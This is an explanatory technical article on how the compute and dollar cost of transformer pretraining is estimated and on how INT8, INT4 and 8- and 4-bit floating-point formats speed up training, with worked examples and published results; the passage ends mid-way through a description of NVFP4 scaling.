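# The efficiency of transformer pretraining and its effect on AI training costs

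## How the cost of a pretraining run is counted

Pretraining is the first and largest-scale stage in building a large language model. A neural network learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text and code. Developers then tune the resulting base model into an assistant or an agent. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. Pretraining a large one uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

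The cost of a pretraining run depends on how many arithmetic operations it needs and how much each operation costs. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 and the cost of training them 3.5-fold, which implies that the price of an operation has fallen by roughly 30% a year. Researchers working on pretraining efficiency try to lower that price further or to reach the same capability with fewer operations.

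### What a transformer computes

A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block mixes information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block then transforms each position separately. Both blocks work mainly by multiplying the lists by large tables of adjustable numbers, called weight matrices. These adjustable numbers are the model's parameters. A final multiplication turns the output into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

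Training repeats the same steps for each batch of text. In the forward pass, the batch goes through the layers and produces predictions. A loss function scores those predictions against the tokens that came next. The backward pass then runs through the layers in reverse and computes how a small change in each parameter would change the loss. Finally, an optimizer adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower the loss.

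Matrix multiplication makes up almost all of this arithmetic, so anything that speeds it up speeds up most of the run. Multiplying a list of 8,192 numbers by a matching square matrix takes about 134 million operations, while rescaling the list or passing it through a simple function takes only a few operations per number. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, explains that the design also suits modern chips because large matrices keep their arithmetic units busy. When two square matrices double in width, multiplying them takes eight times as much arithmetic but requires moving only four times as much data.

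### The 6ND rule

The standard estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the total number of operations (FLOP), N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. It goes back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, who put the cost at about 6N operations per token.

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, the chip multiplies the parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum, which takes two operations. The backward pass calculates the parameter's effect on the loss, which the optimizer uses to update the parameter, and the incoming number's effect on the loss, which the layer below uses to continue the calculation. Each of these takes another multiplication and addition, so the backward pass takes four operations and the total is six.

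The 6ND rule leaves out the arithmetic attention uses to compare each token with the others in its context, which grows with the square of the context length. By the textbook's formula, a model that represents each token as a list of 8,192 numbers and has a context of 8,192 tokens does about one-eighth more arithmetic than 6ND suggests. In this model, the comparisons take as much arithmetic as everything else only when the context reaches around 64,000 tokens. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its feed-forward blocks, N must count only the parameters active for a given token. Authors also differ on whether N includes the tables that convert tokens into numbers. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that Kaplan and colleagues excluded them, while a later DeepMind study counted every parameter.

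### What pretraining loss measures

The loss is the average error in predicting the next token. Raschka (2026) explains it in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The error is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. A probability of one half gives 0.69, and one in a hundred gives 4.6. The average over every token in a text is the cross-entropy loss, or log-perplexity.

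Good prediction and good compression are mathematically equivalent. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, attributes most recent advances in AI to training ever better compressors. Jared Kaplan, the lead author of the 2020 paper and now chief science officer at Anthropic, replied within two weeks in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He describes loss as an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and notes that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

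That independence makes loss convenient for studying pretraining efficiency, but it also means that loss captures only part of what a finished model can do. Comparing scores also requires care because they shift with the training data and with the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, as Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The models must also be scored on the same text. OpenAI scored 13 of its base models on one fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis by Cotra and Denain (2026) for the AI evaluation group METR.

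### From operations to dollars

Dividing the operation count by the speed the chips actually reach gives the chip time, and the price of that time gives the cost:

cost = C ÷ (peak speed × utilization) × price per chip-hour

The division gives a time in seconds, and dividing by 3,600 converts it to hours. Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for one chip in a given number format. Utilization is the share of that peak a run achieves. Utilization is always below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another.

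The example below uses round, illustrative figures that do not describe any particular model.

| Quantity | Illustrative value |
|---|---|
| Parameters | 100 billion (10^11) |
| Training tokens | 10 trillion (10^13) |
| Training compute, 6ND | 6×10^24 FLOP |
| Peak speed of one chip | 10^15 FLOP/s |
| Utilization | 40% |
| Chip time | about 4.2 million chip-hours |
| Price | $2 per chip-hour |
| Cost of the run | about $8.3 million |

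A cluster of 10,000 such chips would finish in a little over 17 days. By the same rule, training OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens took about 3×10^23 FLOP, roughly one-twentieth as much.

Low utilization is easy to overlook and can more than double the cost of a run. *Scaling*, a University of Washington lecture by Farhadi and Pratt (2026), uses the example of Meta's 65-billion-parameter Llama model, whose 1.4 trillion training tokens imply 5.48×10^23 FLOP. If Nvidia A100 chips ran constantly at 4×10^14 FLOP/s, training would take about 380,000 chip-hours and cost $1.5 million at $4 an hour. The real run took 1,022,362 chip-hours, or about $4 million, so the chips averaged about 37% of the assumed speed. Communication between chips accounts for part of the difference. Memory limits can account for more of it, since storing every intermediate result of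 a large batch can take tens of terabytes, so developers often discard some results and recompute them in the backward pass. The 6ND rule does not count this recomputation, so it appears as lower utilization.

The price per chip-hour is uncertain and depends on how it is calculated. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) priced training runs both at cloud rental rates and by spreading the purchase cost of the hardware over its useful life. Rental rates gave costs about twice as high on average, and the researchers expect these to be overestimates because large developers usually own their chips or negotiate private deals. They estimated that GPT-4's final training run cost $40 million in hardware depreciation and energy, while the hardware used for it cost $800 million to buy. They considered their individual estimates accurate only to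 within a factor of three or four, even for models trained on ordinary graphics chips.

The formula also covers only the final training run. Cottier and colleagues assumed that total compute, including experiments, failed attempts and later tuning, is between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run. On that assumption, the total computing cost in the example rises from $8.3 million to between $10 million and $33 million. Research staff are an additional expense, and made up 29% to 49% of total development cost for the four models the study examined in detail.

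### Cheaper operations and fewer operations

There are two routes to a cheaper run, and they act on different parts of the formula.

A developer can make each operation cheaper by using faster or less expensive chips, raising utilization, or using a number format with fewer bits. INT8 training takes the last approach, doing much of the matrix arithmetic on 8-bit integers. It leaves the operation count unchanged, so the example run still needs 6×10^24 FLOP. If the chip ran 8-bit operations at twice the speed, with the same utilization and price, the run would take 2.1 million chip-hours and cost about $4.2 million. The actual saving would be smaller because some of the work in a training run stays in higher precision.

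The alternative is to reach the same capability with fewer operations, through better training methods or better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025, and attributed a 12-fold efficiency gain to the data and a 3.7-fold gain to the models. They compared benchmark scores because loss is not a fair measure when the training text changes.

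The two kinds of savings multiply. Halving both the price per operation and the number of operations cuts the example's cost to a quarter, about $2.1 million. A published figure for training compute would reflect only the smaller number of operations, so such figures are a poor guide to what a run cost.

### Scaling laws and effective compute

To say how much computation a better method saves, researchers need to know what ordinary computation buys. Scaling laws provide that baseline. They are formulas, fitted to many training runs, in which loss falls predictably as models, datasets and compute grow. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, ranks them among the most important empirical findings in deep learning. The form used most often for compute alone is

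L = E + A·C^(−α)

Here L is the loss, and E is the part of it that would remain with unlimited compute, because text is never fully predictable. A and α are constants fitted to the data, and α, which is small, sets how quickly the loss falls toward E as compute grows. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a version without E and found an exponent of about 0.05, so ten times the compute lowered the loss by only 11%. The fitted exponent is larger when the formula includes E, but at an illustrative α of 0.15, halving the part of the loss above E would still take about 100 times the compute.

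This curve assumes that the developer divides the compute sensibly between model size and data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the DeepMind study, trained over 400 models to find that division. They fitted a formula which, in slightly different letters, reads

L = E + P/N^p + Q/D^q

The second term is the penalty for limited model size, and the third is the penalty for limited training. When compute is fixed at C = 6ND, a larger model has to train on fewer tokens, which reduces the size penalty but increases the training penalty. Loss is lowest at a balance between the two. At that balance, both penalties are proportional to C^(−pq/(p+q)), so their sum follows the compute-only law with α = pq/(p+q).

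Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow at about the same rate. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, with the same amount of compute that DeepMind had used for the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, but on four times as much data. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

This work produced a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. The illustrative run uses 100, but at 20 the same budget would pay for training a model of roughly 220 billion parameters on 4.5 trillion tokens, with a somewhat lower loss. Developers often deliberately go well above 20, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run once it has users.

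Scaling-law fits are less reliable far outside the range of the runs they were fitted to. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested how well the Chinchilla formula predicts the loss of larger runs from smaller ones, and the formula's errors grew as the gap in compute widened.

With a baseline curve in hand, the value of a better method becomes a single number. The compute multiplier, m, is how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new one. Effective compute is training compute times that multiplier, a definition that Epoch AI sets out in an essay on software progress. In the scaling law, mC takes the place of C:

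L = E + A·(mC)^(−α)

If a new method has a multiplier of 3, the illustrative run has an effective compute of 1.8×10^25 FLOP, although the chips still perform 6×10^24 FLOP. The developer can spend the same budget on a better model, or match the old model with 2×10^24 FLOP for about $2.8 million.

A single multiplier is accurate only if the new method helps equally at every scale, and some methods do not. The Epoch AI essay cites experiments in which the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older network design, was 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3×10^16. Patel and Han measured their gains at 10^19 FLOP, 600,000 times less compute than the illustrative run uses, so the same improvements could help considerably more or less in that run.

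Number formats can affect the multiplier too. Rounding numbers to 8 bits introduces errors, which can raise the loss a run reaches with a given amount of compute. If an 8-bit run ends at the loss a 16-bit run would have reached with 5% less compute, its multiplier is 0.95. Doubling the speed of arithmetic then cuts the cost of reaching a given loss by about 47% instead of 50%.

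## How INT8 training works and what it saves

INT8 training speeds up pretraining by doing matrix multiplications on 8-bit integers instead of 16-bit floating-point numbers. The multiplication itself runs at two to four times the 16-bit speed, according to *Accurate INT8 Training Through Dynamic Block-Level Fallback* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2025). The integers also take half as much memory. But 8 bits can represent only 256 different values, while the numbers inside a large language model range from tiny fractions into the thousands. INT8 methods differ mainly in how they fit that range into so few values and in which parts of the computation they leave in 16 bits.

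### A quantized linear layer

Most of a transformer's matrix multiplication happens in its linear layers, which multiply activations by weights. The activations are the numbers that represent the text inside the model. They form a matrix X with one row for each token, and the weights form a matrix W. The layer's output is Y = XWᵀ, and each number in Y is the sum of thousands of products of an activation and a weight.

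A quantized layer computes these sums in five steps:

1. Find the largest absolute value in a group of numbers and divide it by 127. The result is the group's scale, s.
2. Divide each number x in the group by s and round to the nearest integer, q = round(x/s). Every q lies between −127 and 127.
3. Multiply the integers from X by the integers from W, pair by pair.
4. Add up the products in a 32-bit integer (INT32). A single product can reach 127 × 127 = 16,129, and a sum of 8,192 products can reach 132 million, which fits easily in 32 bits but not in 16.
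5. Multiply the sum by the scales of X and W, which turns it back into an ordinary floating-point number.

The range stops at −127, although a signed 8-bit integer can also hold −128. *INT v.s. FP* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that the extra negative value usually does no harm in a finished model but gives the gradients a persistent negative bias during training. Dividing by 127 does not fully prevent this, because the 16-bit division is slightly inexact and can push a value past −127, so the researchers explicitly cut off the range at −127.

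Suppose a layer's activations are 0.5, −1.2, 0.03 and 60, where 60 is an outlier. If all four share a scale, that scale is 60/127, or about 0.472, and the layer can represent only multiples of it. If 60 has its own scale, the other three can share a scale of 1.2/127, or about 0.0094.

| Original value | Integer, shared scale | Value recovered | Integer, separate scales | Value recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
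| 0.5 | 1 | 0.472 | 53 | 0.501 |
| −1.2 | −3 | −1.417 | −127 | −1.200 |
| 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.028 |
| 60 | 127 | 60 | 127 | 60 |

The shared scale erases 0.03 and changes −1.2 by 18%. With separate scales, the only error above 1% is on the smallest value.

Suppose the layer multiplies these activations by the weights 1.27, −0.5, 0.8 and 0.02. The weights' scale is 0.01, so they become 127, −50, 80 and 2 with no rounding error. The exact answer is 2.459. With the shared scale, the integer sum is 127 + 150 + 0 + 254 = 531, which converts back to 2.509, an error of 2%. With separate scales, the first three products add up to 13,321 and the outlier's product is 254. These two numbers have different scales, so the chip has to convert each one before adding them. The result, 2.4587, is almost exact but takes two conversions instead of one.

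### How many values share a scale

Per-tensor scaling, which uses one scale for a whole matrix, adds the least overhead. But a single outlier then forces coarser rounding of every other number in the matrix.

A scale per token gives each row of X its own scale, so an outlier affects only its own token. The benefit is limited because outliers in transformers tend to sit in the same few channels, the columns of X, so almost every row contains an outlier and gets a coarse scale. *Exploring Quantization for Efficient Pre-Training of Transformer Language Models* (Chitsaz, Fournier and colleagues, 2024) reports that activation outliers in a small GPT-2 model persisted in the same channels throughout pretraining.

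Giving each channel its own scale would isolate those outliers, but it does not suit the hardware. Each output is a sum over channels k:

Y_ij = Σ_k X_ik · W_jk

A scale that depends only on the token i or the output position j is the same for every term in the sum, so the chip can add up the integers first and apply the scale once at the end. If each channel has its own scale, the scale changes from term to term and the chip would have to apply it inside the sum, which its fast integer units cannot do.

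Per-block scaling is a compromise that divides each matrix into blocks, often 32 or 128 numbers wide, and gives each block its own scale. Within a block, the chip adds up integers, then converts the partial sum to floating point and adds it to a running total. An outlier therefore reduces precision only in its own block. Smaller blocks protect more values from outliers but require more conversions.

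Chen and colleagues worked out how much accuracy this recovers. They describe a group of numbers by its crest factor, κ, which is the largest absolute value divided by the typical (root-mean-square) size. For b-bit integers, and ignoring any rounding of the scales themselves, the ratio of signal to rounding noise in decibels is approximately

4.78 + 6.02·b − 20·log₁₀(κ)

Each extra bit improves accuracy by about 6 decibels, and so does halving the crest factor. The researchers measured crest factors in the weights, activations and gradients of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. When one scale covered a whole channel, three-quarters of the tensors had a crest factor below about 12. With a separate scale for each block of 32 values, that threshold fell to about 3. This fourfold reduction improves accuracy by about 12 decibels, as much as two extra bits would. It also affects how INT8 compares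 with FP8, the 8-bit floating-point format, because in blocks of 32 INT8 is more accurate as long as the crest factor stays below 7.55.

### Which multiplications tolerate rounding

Training puts each linear layer through three multiplications of equal size:

- the output, Y = XWᵀ, in the forward pass;
- the input gradient, ∇X = ∇Y·W, for the layer below;
- the weight gradient, ∇W = ∇YᵀX, for the optimizer.

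Here ∇Y is the gradient that arrives from the layer above. Quantizing the forward multiplication to 8 bits hurts accuracy least. Chitsaz and colleagues pretrained 30 versions of GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model, on about 157 billion tokens each, varying which parts they quantized. They simulated the rounding while computing in 16 bits, so the study measures accuracy but not speed. With 8-bit weights and activations, the model closely matched the unquantized baseline. Adding 8-bit gradients made it noticeably worse.

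Researchers disagree about which of the two gradient multiplications is more sensitive to rounding. In *Stable and low-precision training for large-scale vision-language models* (2023), Wortsman, Dettmers and colleagues identified the weight gradient. Rounding noise grows with the number of products in each sum, and for the weight gradient that number is the batch size times the sequence length, far more than in the other two multiplications. Their method, SwitchBack, therefore computes the output and the input gradient in INT8 but the weight gradient in 16 bits. It uses one scale per token for activations and gradients, and one per tensor for weights.

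SwitchBack was tested on CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, at up to 1 billion parameters. The largest model, trained on 380 million images with Nvidia A100 chips, came within 0.1 percentage points of the BF16 baseline in recognising images. A comparison method that computed all three multiplications in INT8 lost 5.9 points. SwitchBack made training 13% faster than PyTorch's standard linear layer, and 25% faster than a version of that layer without PyTorch's built-in optimizations. The 13% figure is a better estimate of the gain in practice, since developers would normally start from the optimized layer.

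Chitsaz and colleagues, by contrast, found that training was more sensitive to rounding the input gradient, which passes down to lower layers. Rounding it made the loss spike early in training and the run diverge. When they rounded only the weight gradient, which goes into the weight update, the model converged, though to a worse result than the baseline. The two findings are compatible because weight-gradient errors are largest with the huge batches that CLIP uses, but each affects only one layer's update, while an input-gradient error travels through every layer below it.

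Stochastic rounding is part of the remedy. It rounds 2.3 to 3 with a probability of 30% and to 2 otherwise, so the result is correct on average and many small errors tend to cancel. Rounding to the nearest integer would always give 2. According to the survey *Low-Precision Training of Large Language Models* (Hao, Guo and colleagues, 2025), coarse rounding to the nearest value can turn weak gradients and updates into zeros, so the optimizer never responds to them. When Zhang and colleagues applied stochastic rounding to the gradients of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the largest remaining source of gradient error was the rounding of activations. INT8 methods for language models have since computed all three multiplications in 8 bits.

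### Keeping data in 8 bits between operations

SwitchBack and most earlier methods convert numbers to INT8 just before a multiplication and back to 16 bits just after it. The arithmetic becomes faster, but the chip still moves 16-bit data in and out of memory, and the conversions add more reads and writes, so memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can move data, limits the gain. The operations between linear layers, such as normalization, get no faster because they do so little arithmetic that their speed depends almost entirely on memory bandwidth.

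*Jetfire* (Xi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by keeping activations and gradients in INT8 between operations. Each operation reads 8-bit integers and their scales, converts them inside the chip, computes the result, and writes 8-bit integers back. To check that memory was the bottleneck, the researchers ran GELU, a simple function, with its internal arithmetic fixed at 32 bits and changed only the format of the data it read and wrote. Its speed rose almost in proportion to the reduction in data.

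Jetfire gives each 32 × 32 block of the weights, activations and gradients its own scale. It still compares tokens inside attention in 16 bits, and the optimizer updates a 32-bit master copy of the weights.

On an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, a transformer layer 4,096 numbers wide ran 1.42 times as fast with Jetfire as in FP16, and 1.27 times as fast with SwitchBack. At a width of 1,024, both methods were only 7% faster than FP16. Jetfire also cut the memory that activations take by a factor of up to 1.49.

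The accuracy results for language models need more careful reading. Xi and colleagues pretrained GPT-2 models with 124 million, 350 million and 774 million parameters. The losses below are for the largest model, measured on text held out from training. The other column gives the average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, after further tuning.

| 774-million-parameter GPT-2 | Validation loss | GLUE score |
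|---|---|---|
| Floating-point baseline | 2.60 | 83.0 |
| Jetfire | 2.47 | 82.9 |
| SwitchBack | 3.05 | 78.7 |
| INT8 with one scale per tensor | 2.98 | 75.9 |

SwitchBack's poor result is consistent with the channel-outlier explanation, since its per-token scales cannot isolate those outliers. Jetfire's loss is surprisingly low, because rounding should not make a model better at prediction. Xi and colleagues suggested that the rounding noise acts as a regularizer, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely.

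Zhang and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Jetfire's, later proposed information leakage as a different explanation. A 32 × 32 block covers 32 consecutive tokens, and the largest value in the block sets the scale for all of them. The rounded numbers for an early token therefore depend partly on later tokens, and a model can learn to use that dependence to predict them. The researchers pretrained a Llama-style model of 1.5 billion parameters with Jetfire and measured its perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) after 30 billion tokens. Perplexity was 12.24 when they quantized whole passages at once, apparently better than the BF16 baseline's 14.17. It rose to 26.08 when the model received one token at a time, with no later tokens to affect the scales.

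That test used a newer type of model than GPT-2, so it doesn't show how much of the original result came from leakage. The GLUE scores suggest that the GPT-2 models had learned about as much as their baselines. But an INT8 loss is only trustworthy if leakage has been ruled out, and the simplest way to do that is to score the trained model in 16 bits.

### Larger outliers in newer models

Jetfire's trouble with the Llama-style model also comes from a change in transformer design. Llama, Qwen and other recent models use gated linear units (GLUs), in which a feed-forward block multiplies two sets of activations, number by number. When both numbers are large, the product is very large. Zhang and colleagues measured a largest outlier of about 58 in GPT-2 XL and one above 6,500 in Qwen2.5-7B. Some of these outliers appear outside the usual channels and tokens, so giving each row or column its own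 scale can't contain their effect. Even a 32 × 32 block loses nearly all its small values if it includes a number in the thousands.

The outliers are rare, however, and Zhang and colleagues use that fact in a method called fallback quantization. It rounds every block to INT8 as usual. If a block's largest value exceeds a threshold, the method also computes the rounding error and rounds that to INT8 with a second scale. The chip multiplies both parts and adds the results.

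In the four-value example, the first pass uses the shared scale of 0.472 and leaves remainders of 0.028, 0.217, 0.03 and 0. The second pass uses a scale of 0.217/127, or about 0.0017. Together, the two passes recover 0.4998, −1.2, 0.0308 and 60. Because the first pass already represents the outlier, the second can use its whole 8-bit range for the small values. All the arithmetic stays in INT8, and the extra work is proportional to the number of blocks that need a second pass. The method adjusts each layer's threshold during training so that between 10% and 30% of blocks need a second pass.

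The fallback method applies its second quantization pass only to activations in the forward pass. Gradients use stochastic rounding, while attention and the inputs and outputs of the nonlinear functions stay in BF16. Because the second pass handles the worst blocks, the method can use 128 × 128 blocks, which need fewer conversions, and still be about as precise as plain quantization with 32 × 32 blocks. On an RTX 4090, whose INT8 peak is 660 trillion operations a second, multiplication with 32 × 32 blocks reached 270 trillion, and the fallback routine reached 425 trillion.

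In pretraining, the method matched 16-bit accuracy almost exactly. After 30 billion tokens, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached a perplexity of 14.19, compared with 14.17 for BF16. Both models were scored in BF16 so that leakage could not improve the results. Plain block quantization without the second pass reached 14.73.

The effect was larger in fine-tuning. On a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 52.2% after BF16 training and 51.1% with fallback. With plain block quantization, training became unstable and the score was 0.5%. Giving 2.5% of blocks a second pass was enough for training to converge.

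The method's headline speedup of 1.57 times also comes from fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues measured it on Llama-3.1-8B, split across eight RTX 4090 cards. Speedups on smaller models ranged from 1.38 to 1.49 times. These figures cover only computation, not the time the cards spent exchanging data.

### Why the speedup falls short of 2×

On many data-centre chips, the peak speed for INT8 is twice the peak for BF16, which is where the promise of a twofold speedup comes from. It would hold only if a run consisted entirely of INT8 multiplications at peak speed. A simple formula gives a more realistic figure:

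speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f/k + c)

Here f is the share of the original running time that moves to INT8, k is how many times faster that part runs, and c is the time for conversions as a share of the original running time. If 80% of the time moves to INT8 and runs twice as fast, the speedup is 1.67 even if conversions take no time. If conversions take 8% of the original running time, the speedup falls to 1.47.

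The first limit is the work that stays in 16 or 32 bits, such as attention and the optimizer's updates. Chitsaz and colleagues timed GPT-2 models and found that linear layers took more than 80% of the time on short sequences, but a smaller share as sequences grew and attention took up more of the time, so INT8 linear layers speed up long-context training less. SwitchBack also leaves one in three of the linear layers' multiplications in 16 bits, which reduces the saving further. Linear layers make up about 90% of the computation in the models it targets, so f is about 0.6 and the maximum speedup is about 1.43 times, before counting the time spent converting between formats.

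Conversion takes a smaller share of the time as matrices grow, because the multiplication work grows faster than the number of values to convert. In Jetfire's linear layers, conversions and other overhead took 34.5% of the time with a batch of four sequences of 1,024 tokens, but 7.9% with sequences of 8,192 tokens. Large models should therefore come closer to the theoretical gain than the small ones used in most of these experiments.

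Results from consumer graphics cards probably overstate what INT8 training would save a frontier developer, which uses data-centre chips. Some graphics cards, including the RTX 3090, have an INT8 peak four times their BF16 peak. On the RTX 4090, the fallback routine ran about 2.6 times as fast as BF16 multiplication, which is more than any chip with a twofold ratio could achieve. The A800, a data-centre chip, has a twofold ratio, and Zhang and colleagues report a smaller speed gain on it. They add that its general-purpose units, which do the conversions, cannot keep up with its integer units.

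The published measurements also cover only part of a real run: Jetfire's figure is for one transformer layer on one card. Pretraining on thousands of chips also involves a lot of communication, which gets faster only if the chips exchange less data. Jetfire's 8-bit data could help because it halves the volume of activations sent between chips.

### Four-bit integers and training without floating point

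INT4 arithmetic could double speed again but leaves only 15 usable values, from −7 to 7. In 2023, Xi, Li and colleagues tried it for all the linear operations in a transformer in *Training Transformers with 4-bit Integers*. They spread outliers out instead of isolating them, using a Hadamard transform, which replaces a group of numbers with sums and differences of all its members. An outlier of 60 among 31 values near zero becomes 32 values of about 10.6 each. Applying the transform to both activations and weights leaves their product unchanged, so the layer doesn't have to undo it. For gradients, the method splits each number into two 4-bit halves and saves computation by randomly skipping rows that contribute little.

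The INT4 multiplications ran up to 2.2 times as fast as FP16, on a card whose INT4 peak is four times its FP16 peak. Training sped up by 17.8% on average for sufficiently large models, and by 35.1% at best. Accuracy fell clearly even on small models. A translation model pretrained in INT4 lost about one point on the standard quality score, and a small image classifier's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 69.2%. The researchers described INT4 training as not yet mature and said that it did not work well for extremely large models.

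Many systems described as INT4 training use quantization-aware training, which simulates 4-bit rounding while the chip still does the arithmetic in higher precision. LMSYS's *Squeezing 1TB Model Rollout into a Single H200* (2026) describes a pipeline of this kind for reinforcement learning. The pipeline does not reduce the computation needed for training, but converting the finished weights to real 4-bit form lets a model of about a terabyte generate text on a single server.

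Other researchers have trained in 8 bits without any floating point. *Memory-Efficient Integer-Only Training of Deep Neural Networks* (Shalby, Pittorino and Roveri, 2026) describes a method that stores every weight, activation, gradient and optimizer value as an 8-bit integer with a shared power-of-two scale. It accumulates sums in INT32 and uses lookup tables for functions such as the exponential. The method needs stochastic rounding, without which the accuracy of one image classifier dropped from 94.7% to 89.3%.

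Integer-only training mainly saves memory. Trained this way, ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, reached 76.4% accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark using 5.2 GB of memory, compared with 76.7% using 20.8 GB in 32-bit floating point. The two vision transformers in the same study lost more accuracy, about three percentage points each.

Shalby and colleagues left language models to future work, in large part because of the optimizer. Their method supports only a simple optimizer, stochastic gradient descent with momentum, but developers usually train transformers with Adam or a variant of it. Adam divides each update by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. When Chitsaz and colleagues stored those averages as evenly spaced 8-bit integers, the small ones became zero, the updates became enormous, and training diverged.

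### The largest INT8 pretraining runs

Chen and colleagues appear to have run the largest published INT8 pretraining experiments with a 16-bit comparison. They trained 1-billion-parameter language models on 100 billion tokens and 3-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens, and the results were nearly identical to those of BF16 training. Their format, MXINT8, uses a separate power-of-two scale for each group of 32 consecutive numbers. In the forward pass, all 32 numbers belong to the same token, so the scales cannot leak information about later tokens as Jetfire's can.

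| Method | Largest pretraining run | Training compute | Result against the 16-bit baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwitchBack | 1-billion-parameter CLIP, 380 million images | 2.9×10^20 FLOP | 0.1 points lower accuracy |
| Fallback quantization | 1.5-billion-parameter Llama-style model, 30 billion tokens | 2.7×10^20 FLOP | perplexity 14.19 against 14.17 |
| MXINT8 | 3-billion-parameter language model, 200 billion tokens | 3.6×10^21 FLOP | nearly identical |

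The compute figures for the two language models come from the 6ND rule. Even the largest run used only about one-ninetieth as much compute as GPT-3, a 2020 model. Companies may have trained larger models in INT8 without publishing comparisons. The chatbot company Character.AI, for example, trains its own models natively in INT8.

It is uncertain whether the accuracy would hold in a run a thousand times larger. The crest factors from Llama-3.1-8B are encouraging, because Meta trained that model on trillions of tokens and its values still suited INT8 in blocks of 32. But they were measured only on the finished model, and a long run can fail at any point.

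Hardware may matter more than accuracy. Nvidia's recent chips directly support small-block scaling only for floating-point formats. Hao and colleagues describe how Nvidia added FP8 with Hopper, then FP6 and FP4 with Blackwell, although rival chips such as AMD's MI300X offer fast INT8 alongside FP8. Chen and colleagues consider the focus on floating point a mistake and want future accelerators to support MXINT8. By their analysis, integer circuits need less chip area and energy than floating-point circuits for the same throughput.

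## Training in 8-bit and 4-bit floating point

Developers have used floating-point formats for much larger pretraining runs than they have used INT8 for. Nvidia used 4-bit floating-point numbers for much of the arithmetic in pretraining Nemotron 3 Super, a run that took about 500 times the compute of the largest published INT8 comparison.

### Range and precision

A floating-point number has a sign bit, some exponent bits and some mantissa bits. Together they give the value

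(−1)^sign × 1.mantissa × 2^(exponent − bias)

The exponent selects a power of two, and the mantissa divides the gap between it and the next power into equal steps. Extra exponent bits widen the range of values, and extra mantissa bits make the steps finer. Format names give the number of each, so E4M3 has four exponent bits and three mantissa bits.

| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value |
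|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | about 3×10^38 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 |
| FP8, E5M2 | 5 | 2 | 57,344 |
| FP8, E4M3 | 4 | 3 | 448 |
| FP4, E2M1 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

Three mantissa bits give eight steps between one power of two and the next, so rounding changes a number by at most about 6%, whether it is 0.1 or 400. INT8 values are evenly spaced, so the relative error is tiny for the largest numbers but can reach 100% for the smallest.

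The earlier INT8 example used four activations: 0.5, −1.2, 0.03 and 60. With one shared scale, INT8 turned them into 0.472, −1.417, 0 and 60. E4M3 with one shared scale of 60/448 turns them into 0.502, −1.205, 0.0293 and 60.

This property suits gradients, whose sizes vary widely within a matrix and between layers. Nvidia's *Floating-Point 8*, an introduction to FP8 training, recommends E4M3 for the forward pass, which needs more precision, and E5M2 for the backward pass, which needs more range. It also argues that INT8's scaling is too rigid for gradients and for the exponentials inside attention. That argument is strongest when one scale covers a whole matrix, because with smaller blocks the scales themselves supply much of the range.

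### How MXFP8 and NVFP4 work

MXFP8 is one of the microscaling (MX) formats, an open standard that Nvidia's Blackwell chips support directly. Conversion and multiplication take four steps:

1. Find the largest absolute value among 32 consecutive numbers.
2. Divide it by 448 and round the result up to a power of two. This is the block's scale, which takes 8 bits to store.
3. Divide each number by the scale and round to the nearest E4M3 value.
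4. During multiplication, add up the products within a block, multiply the partial sum by the scales of the two blocks, and add the result to a 32-bit running total.

Four bits need finer scaling. FP4 can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. If the four example activations shared one scale, everything except 60 would round to zero. NVFP4, Nvidia's own format, uses blocks of 16 numbers and two levels of scaling:

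1. Find the largest absolute value in the whole matrix and compute a 32-bit scale that maps it to 6 × 448 = 2,688, the largest product of an FP4 number and an E4M3 scale.
2. For each block, divide the largest absolute value by 6, multiply by the matrix scale, and store the result in E4M3.
3. Convert the stored block scale back to the original range, divide the block's numbers by it, and round each to the nearest FP4 value.

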